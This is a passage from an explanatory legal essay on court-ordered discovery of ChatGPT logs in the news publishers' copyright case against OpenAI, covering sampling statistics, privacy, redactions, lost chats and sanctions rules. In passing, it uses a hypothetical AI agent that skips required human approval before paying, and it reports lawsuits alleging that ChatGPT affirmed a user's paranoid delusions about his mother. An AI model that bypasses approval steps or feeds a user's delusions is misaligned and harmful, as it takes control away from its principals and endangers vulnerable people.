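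On October 14 the publishers asked OpenAI to commit to handing over the entire sample. OpenAI refused and offered instead to search the sample and produce the chats connected with the publishers' works. The publishers filed a motion to compel the next day, saying OpenAI had gone back on an agreement. OpenAI says there was no such agreement.

On November 7, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats, without deciding whether it had agreed to. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the existing protective order would fail to protect its users, or why it should be treated differently from Anthropic in a California case, *Concord v. Anthropic*.

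### The Concord sample

In *Concord*, music publishers accuse Anthropic of copying song lyrics. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen used Cochran's formula in the case in May 2025, and in August she ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of five million records. In the passage Wang quoted from the August order, "privacy" refers to the publishers' wish to review the sample without Anthropic watching, not to the privacy of Anthropic's users.

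In a letter to Wang on November 14, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had volunteered to produce the five million records without filtering them for relevance. At least some of OpenAI's lawyers were in a position to know this, because Latham & Watkins, one of the firms defending OpenAI, had represented Anthropic in *Concord*. Since Anthropic had volunteered, Van Keulen never had to decide whether a court could force a developer to produce unfiltered records.

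Anthropic's sample contains five million prompt-output pairs, each a single question and its answer, while OpenAI's contains 20 million whole conversations, most of which presumably include several pairs. A whole conversation gives the other side's experts more context but also reveals more about the user.

OpenAI had the stronger argument on this point. *Concord* is evidence that a large developer found handing over an unfiltered sample tolerable, which helps a court judge burden, but it is weak authority for compelling a developer that objects. Wang needed other reasons, which she gave when she refused to reconsider in early December.

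### The relevance of unrelated chats

On relevance, OpenAI again relied on the publishers' estimate that at most 0.006% of chats were related to their works. It added that the publishers had asked only for logs related to their content. The publishers answered that 14 to 24% of chats were relevant, citing an OpenAI research paper that classified that share as "Seeking Information". OpenAI replied that this category includes questions such as how to poach an egg.

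Wang found all 20 million chats relevant. Those that reproduced the publishers' articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defense. OpenAI argues that training on the articles was fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. Part of its argument is that people overwhelmingly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news. Because that argument relies on what most users do, it makes most users' chats relevant. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that defends itself by arguing that its model rarely misbehaves.

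OpenAI had proposed a narrower way to test its defense. It would search the chats for the publishers' works, using search terms and n-gram matching, which finds runs of consecutive words that two texts share, and produce the chats that matched. For everything else, the parties would use classifiers, programs that label a chat by its topic or purpose. Nobody outside the company would read the text of those chats. Both sides had already used n-gram matching on the training data. OpenAI complained that neither of Wang's orders mentioned the proposal.

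Under that plan, the publishers would have had to trust that the search found what it should. N-gram matching finds copied passages but can miss a close paraphrase, and the dispute over "Seeking Information" suggests that a label reveals little without the text. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that when the producing party runs the search, it also controls the tools and the rules for what counts as a match. The other side may then be unable to check whether the results are complete.

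In large document cases, the usual way to check what a search missed is to read some of the discarded records at random. That works badly when relevant records are this rare. Suppose the publishers read 3,000 discarded chats and found nothing relevant. Statistically, up to about 0.1% of the discarded chats could still be relevant, or 20,000 chats, far more than the 200 to 1,200 the publishers expected to find in the whole sample. To rule out more than about 100 missed chats, they would have to read 600,000.

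As a compromise, the publishers' experts could have run their own searches over the full text and read only the hits. That would have solved most of the verification problem and exposed far fewer people, though the experts would still have needed to read some non-hits to improve their searches.

OpenAI argued in its objection to Stein that Rule 26 required Wang to choose the less burdensome method. The part of the rule it cited concerns evidence available from "some other source" that is more convenient or cheaper. OpenAI was proposing a different way to search the same source, so the text gave it only modest support. Stein affirmed Wang's orders on January 5, 2026, finding that OpenAI had identified no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible. He also held that Wang did not have to explain why she had rejected OpenAI's alternative. That holding saves judges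 work, but it gives future parties little guidance on when a filtered production would be enough.

### The users' privacy

OpenAI's de-identification removed names, contact details and identifying numbers. OpenAI told the court several times that the process was never designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, source code or a trading strategy. Such details sometimes identify a person when combined. In 2006, AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users under code numbers, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

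Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complained that nobody had asked the users or even notified them. It counted 20 million people, but the order covered 20 million conversations, and one person can have many. In a letter of November 12, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence.

OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which the federal appeals court covering New York overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations in an insider-trading case. The court said that the trial judge should have limited disclosure to relevant conversations, and that a protective order was not enough because the other side would still hear the recordings. OpenAI also cited *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), in which a New York magistrate judge used search terms to narrow the production of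 customers' chats with a weight-loss service.

Wang distinguished *Noom* because even the unrelated chats were relevant in this case. She accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere, but found them adequately protected by the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, de-identification, and the protective order. OpenAI reasonably replied that leaving out billions of chats did not protect the privacy of a person whose chat was in the sample.

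Stein thought *Rajaratnam* was a poor comparison because it involved secret recordings that might have been illegal, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as writing that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. His point about legality is persuasive, but the one about voluntary disclosure is less so. People who typed their symptoms into ChatGPT in 2023 had chosen to tell OpenAI, but few would have imagined a newspaper's lawyers reading them. However, the same is true of emails and bank records, which courts regularly order companies to produce.

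OpenAI also accused the Times of a double standard. The newspaper had resisted handing over 82,150 of its staff's logs from an internal tool called ChatExplorer, citing the burden and the legal privilege that protects reporters' confidential material, and Wang had declined to order it to do so. According to OpenAI, she never explained why the Times's private information deserved more protection than that of people uninvolved in the case. The privilege may explain part of the difference, because most people's chats have no equivalent protection, but it doesn't explain why producing 82,150 logs would be a disproportionate burden if producing 20 million would not.

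Business users got more privacy than consumers. At the May 2025 hearing, Wang directed the parties to investigate OpenAI's API logs using classifiers and other information that did not reveal content. An agent like the wholesaler's runs through an API, so a plaintiff who wants to know how often such agents skip approval might get labels and counts instead of the text the publishers got. Those labels may not record whether an agent asked for approval before paying.

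### What the publishers received

The first OpenAI data the publishers inspected, in the fall of 2024, was training data. OpenAI provided laptops in a single room in San Francisco, an arrangement the parties called the "sandbox". The News Plaintiffs say that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, that OpenAI refused to install some of the software they supplied, and that it shut down searches in progress. They also say that in November OpenAI's engineers erased all of the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server) set aside for them.

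OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* gives a different account. It says the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that the change wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. It also says that no actual data was lost and that the Times only had to run the searches again. Both accounts come from the parties, but they agree that the publishers' work was on equipment OpenAI controlled, which is a weakness of any inspection on the developer's premises.

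OpenAI produced the 20 million chats on December 15, 2025, while its objection was still pending before Stein. It says it gave access under controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing data not directly relevant to the case. According to a sworn declaration that the publishers cite, the text contained more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per chat.

At a hearing on January 15, Wang called the number "mind boggling" and said that OpenAI had added layers of redaction until the data was "unusable". Her remarks from the bench carry less weight than a written finding, but they were her own judgment and not the publishers' allegation. OpenAI said it had used an AI redaction tool and strengthened it for this production. In a November footnote, it had warned her that producing every chat, instead of only the relevant ones, would lead it to strengthen the process,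 but gave no hint there that the result would be unreadable.

A week after the hearing, OpenAI supplied a second version with fewer redactions. The publishers say it still hides many of their own names and web domains, which are the words they need to search for. If so, a search could miss a chat that quotes the Times by name, and any count of matches would be too low.

Some of the chats were also not the ones the publishers had picked. According to the publishers, OpenAI replaced over a million of them because it had deleted the originals, even though Wang had ordered it in May 2025 to stop deleting logs. In a January 22 email, OpenAI's lawyers disclosed another 731,402 replacements, which the company attributed to a "processing error". The publishers describe each group as 5% of the sample and the total as 10%, or over two million chats. But one million plus 731,402 is only about 1.73 million,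 or 8.7%, so the deleted group would have to be nearer 1.27 million to make 10%. The exact number of deleted chats is not public.

The publishers' expert concluded that the replacements made the sample less representative. The publishers say it now underrepresents chats in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This is also an allegation, and the expert's numbers are redacted. In its response to the July 2026 motion for sanctions, OpenAI accused the publishers of looking for a way to avoid proving their case and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

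### The order for another 88 million

In late January 2026 the publishers questioned Vincent Monaco, the employee OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf. They say they learned from his testimony that OpenAI had assembled large collections of ChatGPT conversations for internal tests. Three days later they asked the court for a collection of 78 million conversations. OpenAI objected that the collections were unrepresentative, incomplete and useless to the case.

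On March 9, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce that collection and another of 10 million chats. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes the order, which also required the parties to agree on how to de-identify the chats. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that they were to work out the details in a confidential settlement conference. Wang also found that Monaco was inadequately prepared for the deposition and that the pattern of objections had obstructed the questioning. She did not rule that day on the separate accusation that OpenAI had deliberately hidden the collections.

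The 88 million chats are valuable partly because of their age. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that users generated them before OpenAI installed a filter to stop the model from repeating protected books and articles, so they may show what the model did without the filter. But they can't show how often it repeated articles afterwards, and the publishers say the chats contain no data on web pages the model retrieved. The collection is more than four times as large as the 20 million, but it may be less informative about overall rates because OpenAI gathered it for its own purposes.

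In May 2026, when the publishers asked which file contained the 78 million logs, OpenAI answered that the collection had been available to them since April 2025 on the machine used to inspect training data. The publishers say this makes no sense, given how hard OpenAI had fought the request. If OpenAI is right, the publishers spent months seeking an order for logs they could already inspect. A company can technically make logs available without the other side knowing what they are. OpenAI had also told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs.

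### What a sample can prove

Suppose an expert searches all 20 million chats for some behavior and finds no cases. If the chats are a random sample and the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* chats is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

For a sample of 20 million chats, the bound is 0.000015%. OpenAI had tens of billions of chats, and at that rate 20 billion chats could include about 3,000 cases. A developer could therefore truthfully report finding no cases in a sample of 20 million even if its model had shown the behavior thousands of times.

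Many disputes don't need such precision. If the wholesaler's developer claims that its agent skips approval less than once in 10,000 runs, a random sample of 30,000 runs with no failures would support the claim. A sample of that size is a much more reasonable request in a $200,000 case, provided somebody can recognize a skipped approval in the logs.

Missing logs can do more damage than a small sample. Let *m* be the share of the sample that is missing and *r* the rate of the behavior in the logs that remain. If none of the missing logs contained the behavior, the rate in the full sample would be (1 − m)r. If all of them did, it would be (1 − m)r + m. The true sample rate lies somewhere between, and the gap is always *m*, however large the sample. With 5% missing, the range looks like this:

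| Rate in the remaining logs | Lowest possible sample rate | Highest possible sample rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.006% | 0.0057% | 5.0057% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 5.95% |
| 30% | 28.5% | 33.5% |

A finding that 30% of users ask for help with writing would still hold after the loss, but a finding that the model never copies articles would not hold on this arithmetic alone, because all of the missing million chats could be cases of copying. The upper limit on the rate of copying would rise from 0.000015% to 5%, more than 300,000 times as high. The wholesaler's developer would have the same problem if it lost 1,500 of the 30,000 runs, since the agent could have skipped approval in every one of them.

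The missing chats almost certainly don't all contain copied articles. If they had disappeared at random, the expert would have 19 million chats instead of 20 million, and if none of those contained copying, there could still be about 3,160 cases in 20 billion chats, instead of 3,000. The effect of the loss depends on how different the missing chats are. If a fraction *m* of the chats is missing, the remaining chats contain the behavior at rate *r*, and the missing ones are *k* times as likely to contain it, then the rate in the full sample is r(1 + m(k − 1)). With 5% missing, chats that are twice as likely to be relevant would raise the rate by only 5%, and they would have to be 21 times as likely to double it.

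OpenAI's substitutions keep the total at 20 million, but the replacement chats don't show what the deleted ones contained. An expert would have to identify and remove the replacements before applying the formula. The publishers picked the original chats from a list of metadata, so they should at least have the dates of the missing ones. Comparing these with the dates of the surviving chats could show whether the losses cluster around a particular model version or event, although chats from the same day may have nothing else in common.

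## Lost or deleted logs and the penalties for them

When logs are missing, an expert can estimate how much they might change a result, and a judge then has to decide which side bears the loss. Federal judges mostly apply Rule 37(e), which took its present form in December 2015.

### The steps of Rule 37(e)

The judge works through four questions. If the answer to any of them is no, the rule provides no penalty.

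1. Did the party have a duty to preserve the data?
2. Is the data lost?
3. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it?
4. Is it impossible to restore the data, or to replace it through other discovery?

If all four answers are yes, the penalty depends on harm and intent. If the loss prejudices the other side, meaning it hurts their ability to make their case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The judge might bar the party that lost the data from using certain evidence, or let both sides tell the jury about the loss. The judge may order an adverse inference only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the data's use in the lawsuit. With that finding, the judge may also dismiss a plaintiff's case or enter judgment against a defendant without a trial.

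Suppose the wholesaler's letter reaches the developer ten days after the payment, nobody tells the engineers, and the trace is automatically deleted on schedule. The developer had a duty to preserve the trace and failed to take reasonable steps to do so. If the wholesaler's own copy and the bank's records can replace what was lost, the rule provides no remedy. If only the developer had the trace, a judge could let the wholesaler tell the jury that the developer deleted it after a warning. But the judge could not tell the jury to presume that the trace showed a skipped approval, because forgetting to stop a deletion job is not an attempt to hide anything.

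### Why negligence is no longer enough

The wholesaler would once have done better in New York. In *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge Financial* (2002), a company had failed to produce emails from its backup tapes in time for trial. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court covering New York, held that a judge could order an adverse inference even if the company had only been negligent. The court reasoned that a party that needs a missing document is equally badly off whether its opponent shredded or mislaid it, and that whoever lost the document should bear the risk that it was damaging.

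Other appeals courts required bad faith. The committee that drafted the 2015 amendment wanted one national standard, partly because companies feared the strictest courts and were spending heavily to keep far more data than they needed. It also rejected *Residential Funding* by name, reasoning that someone who destroys a document to keep it out of court probably thinks it is damaging, while someone who loses one by accident may have lost a document that would have helped them.

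The logic is sound, but it concerns only what the missing evidence probably contained. It doesn't address the fairness argument, which the amendment leaves to the milder curative measures. This matters a lot for model logs because most of them disappear through automatic deletion, and few companies will have left a written plan to destroy them.

In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the Second Circuit confirmed that the intent requirement had replaced its old standard for electronic evidence. A man who had sued police officers for excessive force asked for an adverse-inference instruction about missing Taser video, and the court upheld the trial judge's refusal to give one. Some New York judges had required clear and convincing evidence of intent, but the court held that a preponderance is enough, meaning that intent is more likely than not. A plaintiff therefore has to prove something harder than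 before 2015, but by the ordinary civil standard.

### Disobeying an order, and the court's inherent power

Rule 37(b) applies when a party disobeys a discovery order. The judge does not have to find that data is lost or that anyone meant to hide it. The available penalties include treating disputed facts as established, barring evidence or arguments, and ending the case. The party must also pay the expenses it caused unless it had a substantial justification. Judges in the Second Circuit consider whether the disobedience was willful, how long it lasted, whether anyone had warned the party, and whether a milder penalty would work.

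In *Channel One Russia v. Infomir* (2019), Russian broadcasters failed for more than two years to produce a file recording internet traffic, despite several orders. When they produced it, the judge barred them from relying on it.

A requesting party has a strong reason to seek a preservation order even though the duty to preserve already exists, because with an order it can ask for severe penalties without proving that the defendant intended to deprive it of the data. The defendant can object that this evades the 2015 amendment when the disobedience consists of losing electronic data. It can also argue that an order to keep logs is not an order "to provide or permit discovery", as the rule requires. The second objection seems weaker, since preservation exists only to make later discovery possible.

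Federal courts also have an inherent power to punish bad-faith conduct. The Supreme Court held in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991) that judges may use this power even where a rule covers the same conduct. But the 2015 committee wrote that the new Rule 37(e) bars courts from relying on it for lost electronic data. The power is therefore more useful against a party that misled the court than against one that deleted logs.

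### Google's deleted chats

Epic Games sued Google in August 2020 over its control of Android apps. Google's staff used an internal chat service that deleted one-on-one messages after 24 hours by default. Google kept that default for the several hundred employees covered by its litigation hold, and left each of them to decide which conversations were relevant and to turn the history setting on. In October 2020 it nevertheless assured the court that it had taken appropriate steps to preserve evidence.

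After a hearing, James Donato, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled in March 2023 that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them out of the litigation. Google could easily have kept them by switching history on centrally, and some employees had asked one another to turn history off before discussing something sensitive. Donato ordered Google to pay the other side's legal costs on the issue. He said he would not decide an antitrust case on the basis of lost chats, and he put off choosing any further penalty until he had seen the rest of the evidence.

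At the Epic v. Google trial in late 2023, Judge James Donato told jurors that they could, but did not have to, infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavorable to Google. The jury found for Epic, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. The instruction's effect on the verdict is unknown, because Epic had plenty of other evidence and juries don't give reasons. In the government's separate case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta criticized the same chat practice in 2024 but imposed no penalty, because a penalty would not have changed his conclusions.

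### The publishers' motion against OpenAI

The news publishers asked Judge Wang for penalties several times before they filed a full motion. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* describes a letter asking her to hold OpenAI in contempt. Bloomberg Law reported that she postponed a decision in March 2026. She postponed it again in April, when she ordered a second deposition of Vincent Monaco, OpenAI's designated witness. According to a news report reposted by Currier, she said the outcome would depend on how he did at the deposition, and that she might impose fines or recommend treating some of his answers as admissions.

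The publishers filed their motion on July 9. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) quotes Robin Feldman, a law professor, who called such a filing an unusual step that "makes the judge get down in the mud".

The News Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of destroying virtually all its API logs and billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary, and then more than a million of the chats chosen for the 20-million-chat sample. They also say that after the Times sued, OpenAI compressed a total of tens of billions of consumer chats, on at least 24 occasions, so that nobody could search them. Most of the exact figures are blacked out.

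### Project Giraffe

The publishers' argument about motive relies largely on Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal effort to stop its models from repeating copyrighted text. The News Plaintiffs say it began in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and produced a filter that could block such output. It also required tools for searching the training data, removing personal details from chats, and testing how the models behaved. By June 2023, the staff had collected 78 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations.

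The parties dispute whether OpenAI concealed what the project could do. OpenAI disclosed the project's name, "Giraffe", in a list of search terms it sent the publishers in June 2024, and it produced some of the project's datasets a year later. The publishers say they learned what the project could do only on April 8, 2026, when Monaco testified for the second time, six weeks after fact discovery ended.

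They contrasted his testimony with what OpenAI had told the court earlier. In May 2025, Monaco swore that OpenAI's infrastructure had no way to search a large set of decompressed chats for specific content, and that engineers would have to design one. In August 2025, he swore that 20 million records was far more than he had ever de-identified with the software OpenAI planned to use. But the company already had 78 million de-identified chats.

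The August statement could be literally true, since it concerned Monaco's own experience with one piece of software, but it was a poor guide for a judge deciding how large a sample OpenAI could manage. The May statement is harder to defend if Giraffe's tools could search tens of millions of chats for copied passages. OpenAI said in February 2025 that the Giraffe tool the publishers identified did not work in a way that matched their request. A year later it said that the project's analysis addressed a different, though closely related, question. Both explanations may be right, since a test for whether a model repeats known training passages is not necessarily a search for everything the Times ever published. Also, 78 million chats are less than half a percent of even 20 billion.

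Outsiders can't resolve this because most of the testimony about what the tools did is redacted. The public mainly has the publishers' description of what Monaco admitted.

### The five remedies

| What the publishers want | Legal basis they offer | Must the judge find intent to deprive? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. OpenAI may not rely on the 20 million chats for any purpose | Rules 37(b) and 37(e)(1); inherent power | No |
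| 2. The court finds that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying of the publishers' work into answers and use of it to support them | Rules 37(b), (c), (d) and (e); inherent power | Yes for lost logs under Rule 37(e); no under the other parts |
| 3. OpenAI may not argue the contrary | The same | The same |
| 4. The jury hears that these findings are binding | The same | The same |
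| 5. OpenAI pays legal fees, expert fees and costs | Rules 37(b) and (d); inherent power | No |

Rule 37(c) covers evidence a party failed to disclose or update, and Rule 37(d) covers failures to answer requests or to send a prepared witness. The publishers also want the judge to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs.

They could still use the 20 million chats themselves, as examples of how ChatGPT handles their articles but not as a representative sample. This is less one-sided than it sounds, because a chat that copies an article is good evidence of that copying even if other chats are missing, whereas OpenAI's claim about what users overwhelmingly do depends on the sample being representative.

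The second remedy, treating facts as established, goes much further. The News Plaintiffs argue that Rule 37(e)(1), the provision for curing prejudice, allows it. However, that power comes from Rule 37(b). Rules 37(c) and (d) refer back to 37(b), but (e)(1) does not. The 2015 committee also warned judges against curative measures that have the effect of the severe ones. A binding finding about what lost logs contained has the effect of an adverse inference, so for logs that are permanently lost, the publishers must prove either intent or the violation of a court order.

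### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the publishers' sanctions motion in mid-August. MLex quotes the company describing its discovery work as "one of the largest, most complex, and unprecedented productions in American litigation history". OpenAI also argues that the motion mischaracterizes what happened and treats routine practice in a hard-fought case as misconduct, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). When the publishers filed the motion, a company spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade users' privacy, according to the Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

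OpenAI can answer particular charges, as it did in earlier filings. When the publishers suggested in May 2025 that it had deleted data in response to events in the lawsuit, OpenAI told the court that this was "unequivocally false". It said that the publishers' own chart made another cause evident, which is redacted. In early 2026, it told Wang that the 78 million chats were not a new source because they came from the same body of data as the 20 million sample. That weakens the claim that OpenAI was hiding something unique, but it doesn't explain why the publishers had to wait so long for chats that were already de-identified.

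On its public page about the lawsuit, OpenAI in turn accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's own extensive use of OpenAI's models, and says that nobody disputed this in court. If that is true, it weakens the newspaper's position to complain, but it doesn't restore any ChatGPT logs or excuse a violation of Wang's order.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion by early December 2026. OpenAI's page lists court filings and orders up to October, but no decision on sanctions. OpenAI filed its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) on September 4, so Judge Stein may have to decide what the evidence proves before or while the court decides which evidence OpenAI may use.

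### How the motion fares under the rules

From December 2023 on, OpenAI plainly had a duty to preserve relevant evidence, but it is less clear whether that duty covered every deleted chat. Wang refused to order wholesale preservation in January 2025, which gives OpenAI a credible argument that it acted reasonably until then. That argument fails for the sampled chats, because OpenAI knew exactly which records to keep once the publishers had picked them in August 2025.

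As a reasonable step, the publishers say, OpenAI could have searched each month's chats for the publishers' content before deleting or compressing the chats. Project Giraffe matters most to this argument. OpenAI told the court in January 2025 that it had no existing way to pick out chats with that content, and in March that building one would take at least several months. Its search of the API logs after the Times sued and its later court-ordered search of recent chats make it harder to believe that keeping every chat was its only option, though they don't prove that a monthly search of all chats was practical.

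OpenAI has said that it can't recover the deleted chats. A new random sample could replace them for estimating a rate if the deletions were unrelated to content, but it couldn't prove what a particular deleted chat contained. Copies of some of the older lost chats might survive in the Giraffe collections, but nobody has publicly shown whether they do.

Prejudice is probably the easiest requirement for the publishers to meet. New York judges require only evidence plausibly suggesting that a lost record could have helped, not proof that it was conclusive. The sample of 20 million logs is also the publishers' main evidence of how ChatGPT used web pages it fetched while answering.

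The argument that OpenAI violated Wang's May 2025 order is simpler but covers fewer deletions. The order applied only "on a going-forward basis", so it does not cover the API logs and chats that OpenAI deleted in 2024, and the duty to keep new logs under it ended in September 2025. It might cover the sampled chats, depending on when between August and December they disappeared, which is not public. The publishers say Monaco conceded that OpenAI had considered how to comply, decided it would be hard and taken no steps, but his words are redacted. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether the company had complied, "given how explicit" her order was.

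On the public record, the court will probably award some legal costs, given Wang's findings about Monaco's first deposition. Barring OpenAI from presenting the sample as representative would also be a proportionate response to the missing chats. In *Medcenter v. WebMD* (2024), another New York judge barred a publisher from using evidence derived from lost database records, without needing to find intent. The case for a binding finding of "substantial and systematic" copying is much weaker unless the redacted testimony is as damaging as the publishers say.

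### Is compressed data lost?

The compressed chats are not lost in the ordinary sense. OpenAI retrieved and decompressed 20 million of them for the sample, so the rest are presumably recoverable too. Rule 37(e) does not apply to data a company can restore, and on that reading the 24 rounds of compression are irrelevant to the case.

OpenAI told the publishers that each additional record would take more computing and engineering work, and it argued for a smaller sample on that basis. A company that makes evidence expensive to retrieve and then objects to the expense gains much of what it would gain by deleting the evidence. Two older New York decisions differ on whether the duty to preserve data includes keeping it accessible. In *Treppel v. Biovail* (2006), a magistrate judge said that moving data into a less accessible form after the duty begins violates that duty. In *Quinby v. WestLB*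 (2005), another found no obligation to keep data in an accessible form, though he later refused to let a company make its opponent pay to restore data that the company itself had made inaccessible.

Making the company pay seems the better answer for model logs. A random sample from compressed storage estimates a rate as well as one from searchable tables. Compression does make it harder to find a handful of rare chats, because that requires searching everything, but money can solve that problem and can't recover deleted chats. A judge could order OpenAI to decompress a larger sample at its own expense without ruling on its motives.

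### Intent when deletion is automatic

When an automated job deletes logs, evidence of intent has to concern the people who left it running. Donato relied on this kind of circumstantial evidence in the Google case. The company knew that the job was destroying messages, could easily have stopped it, and told the court that it was preserving evidence properly.

The publishers say OpenAI's conduct fits the same pattern. They cite decisions in which judges inferred intent because bad faith was the only credible explanation for a loss. They also cite Stein, who now presides over their case and ruled in 2021 that a judge may infer intent from a failure to preserve evidence even when the party offers a credible explanation. If Stein takes the same view here, OpenAI's innocent reasons for deleting chats won't necessarily protect it.

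Unlike Google's employees, who were deleting their own words and in some cases plainly wanted no record, ChatGPT's users deleted chats for their own reasons, under a policy that OpenAI had before anyone sued. Stopping the deletion meant breaking a promise to those users, so OpenAI had a reason to resist that was unrelated to the Times. It also opposed preservation openly, in court and in public, which is hard to square with an attempt to destroy evidence in secret. Even if OpenAI knew that the policy would destroy some relevant chats, that doesn't show it kept the policy for that purpose.

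Evidence on three questions would settle the matter: whether anyone shortened a retention period after the complaint, whether OpenAI exempted the logs it expected to need from deletion while letting others be deleted, and whether the lawyers who told the court that a search was impractical knew about Giraffe. The News Plaintiffs say at least one outside lawyer did know about Giraffe, and they cite a log of documents OpenAI withheld as privileged.

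Much of the evidence in such disputes is in communications between a company and its lawyers, which courts normally protect from disclosure. Authors suing OpenAI face this obstacle over the company's deletion of data from pirated books. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* reports that Wang had mostly rejected OpenAI's claims of privilege over related documents, and that three lawyers expected her to read the disputed records in private before deciding. When software deletes data automatically, such records may be the only direct evidence of why nobody switched the software off.

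### What an adverse inference can prove

The less a company knew about what its logs contained, the less a court can infer from their destruction. Suppose a company is *k* times as likely to destroy logs that would hurt it as logs that would help it. Learning that it destroyed the logs then multiplies by *k* the odds that they were damaging. If the odds were even beforehand and *k* is 4, the probability rises from 50% to 80%. If a scheduled job deletes every log after 30 days, *k* is 1 and the probability doesn't change.

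A Google employee who deletes a message knows what it said, so *k* could be high. Nobody at OpenAI had read billions of chats, so even if the company deliberately let them be deleted, that would mostly show what it feared they contained. The Giraffe tests could change this, because a company that had measured how often its model copied articles would have a fair idea of what the deleted chats contained. But in that case the test results would be much better evidence than an inference from the deletion. The publishers have received some of those results. They also asked for any tests OpenAI ran after the lawsuits began, or at least a list of those it was withholding as privileged, but Wang refused for the time being.

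An adverse inference also doesn't show how often a model did something. A jury told that lost logs were unfavorable still doesn't know whether the model copied an article in one chat out of a thousand or one in a million. A judge can go further and declare a fact established under Rule 37(b), but the rule limits that declaration to "purposes of the action". It would settle a point between the Times and OpenAI, and a researcher would be wrong to cite it later as a measurement of ChatGPT. The same applies to a presumption under Europe's new product liability rules, which let courts presume a product defective if its maker fails to disclose evidence.

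The penalties still reduce what a party can gain by destroying logs, and they spare its opponent from having to prove the contents of a record it never saw. In the wholesaler's case, a presumption that the agent skipped approval might lead to the right payment to the right company, but the developer's other customers would still not know whether their agents skip approval too.

A curative measure that produces new information would help them more. A judge might order a developer that lost its traces to pay for controlled tests of the same model version, designed by the other side's expert, or to produce the results of tests it had already run. Rule 37(e)(1) allows measures to cure prejudice without listing them, so its text doesn't seem to rule this out. This would work only if the developer had kept the model.

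## Records of a single incident in death and injury cases

The publishers need millions of chats because their case is about what ChatGPT usually does, whereas a family suing over a death needs one person's conversations and the records of what the company did about them. A random sample is of little use to the family, because a sample of 20 million from 20 billion conversations has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any given conversation, and de-identification would hide whose it was.

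A developer's objection that a request is too burdensome is weak when the request covers a single account. Completeness matters more here than in a statistical sample, where losing 5% of the records makes an estimate less certain. Losing the last conversation before a death could decide the case. It can also be unclear who is entitled to the records, because the user may be dead and the injured person may never have used the product.

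### The logs in four lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the chats on his phone, so they could quote them at length when they sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company thoroughly documented the themes of the conversations and could have stopped them, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The phone would not have shown what OpenAI's staff knew about the conversations, so the parents would need discovery to prove who at the company knew about them.

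OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the parents had quoted selectively, and it filed the transcripts under seal. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. That claim and the parents' quotations could both be accurate, which is a good reason to read the whole record. Only the two sides have the full text, and the court does not appear to have issued a public ruling on access to the logs.

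Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Adams had never used ChatGPT, but her executor, First County Bank, sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that the chatbot had fed her son's delusions about her (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025). Soelberg had posted several hours of YouTube videos of himself scrolling through his chats. In some of the chats, ChatGPT affirmed his beliefs that a printer was a surveillance device and that his mother had tried to poison him. But *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the public chats, which include only what he chose to film, contain no specific conversation about killing himself or his mother.

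The bank says that OpenAI refused to provide the full history. According to Dataconomy (2025), the bank also says the company cited a separate confidentiality agreement. Such an agreement may explain why a company doesn't volunteer records, but it doesn't normally block discovery, because a judge can order the company to produce them under a protective order.

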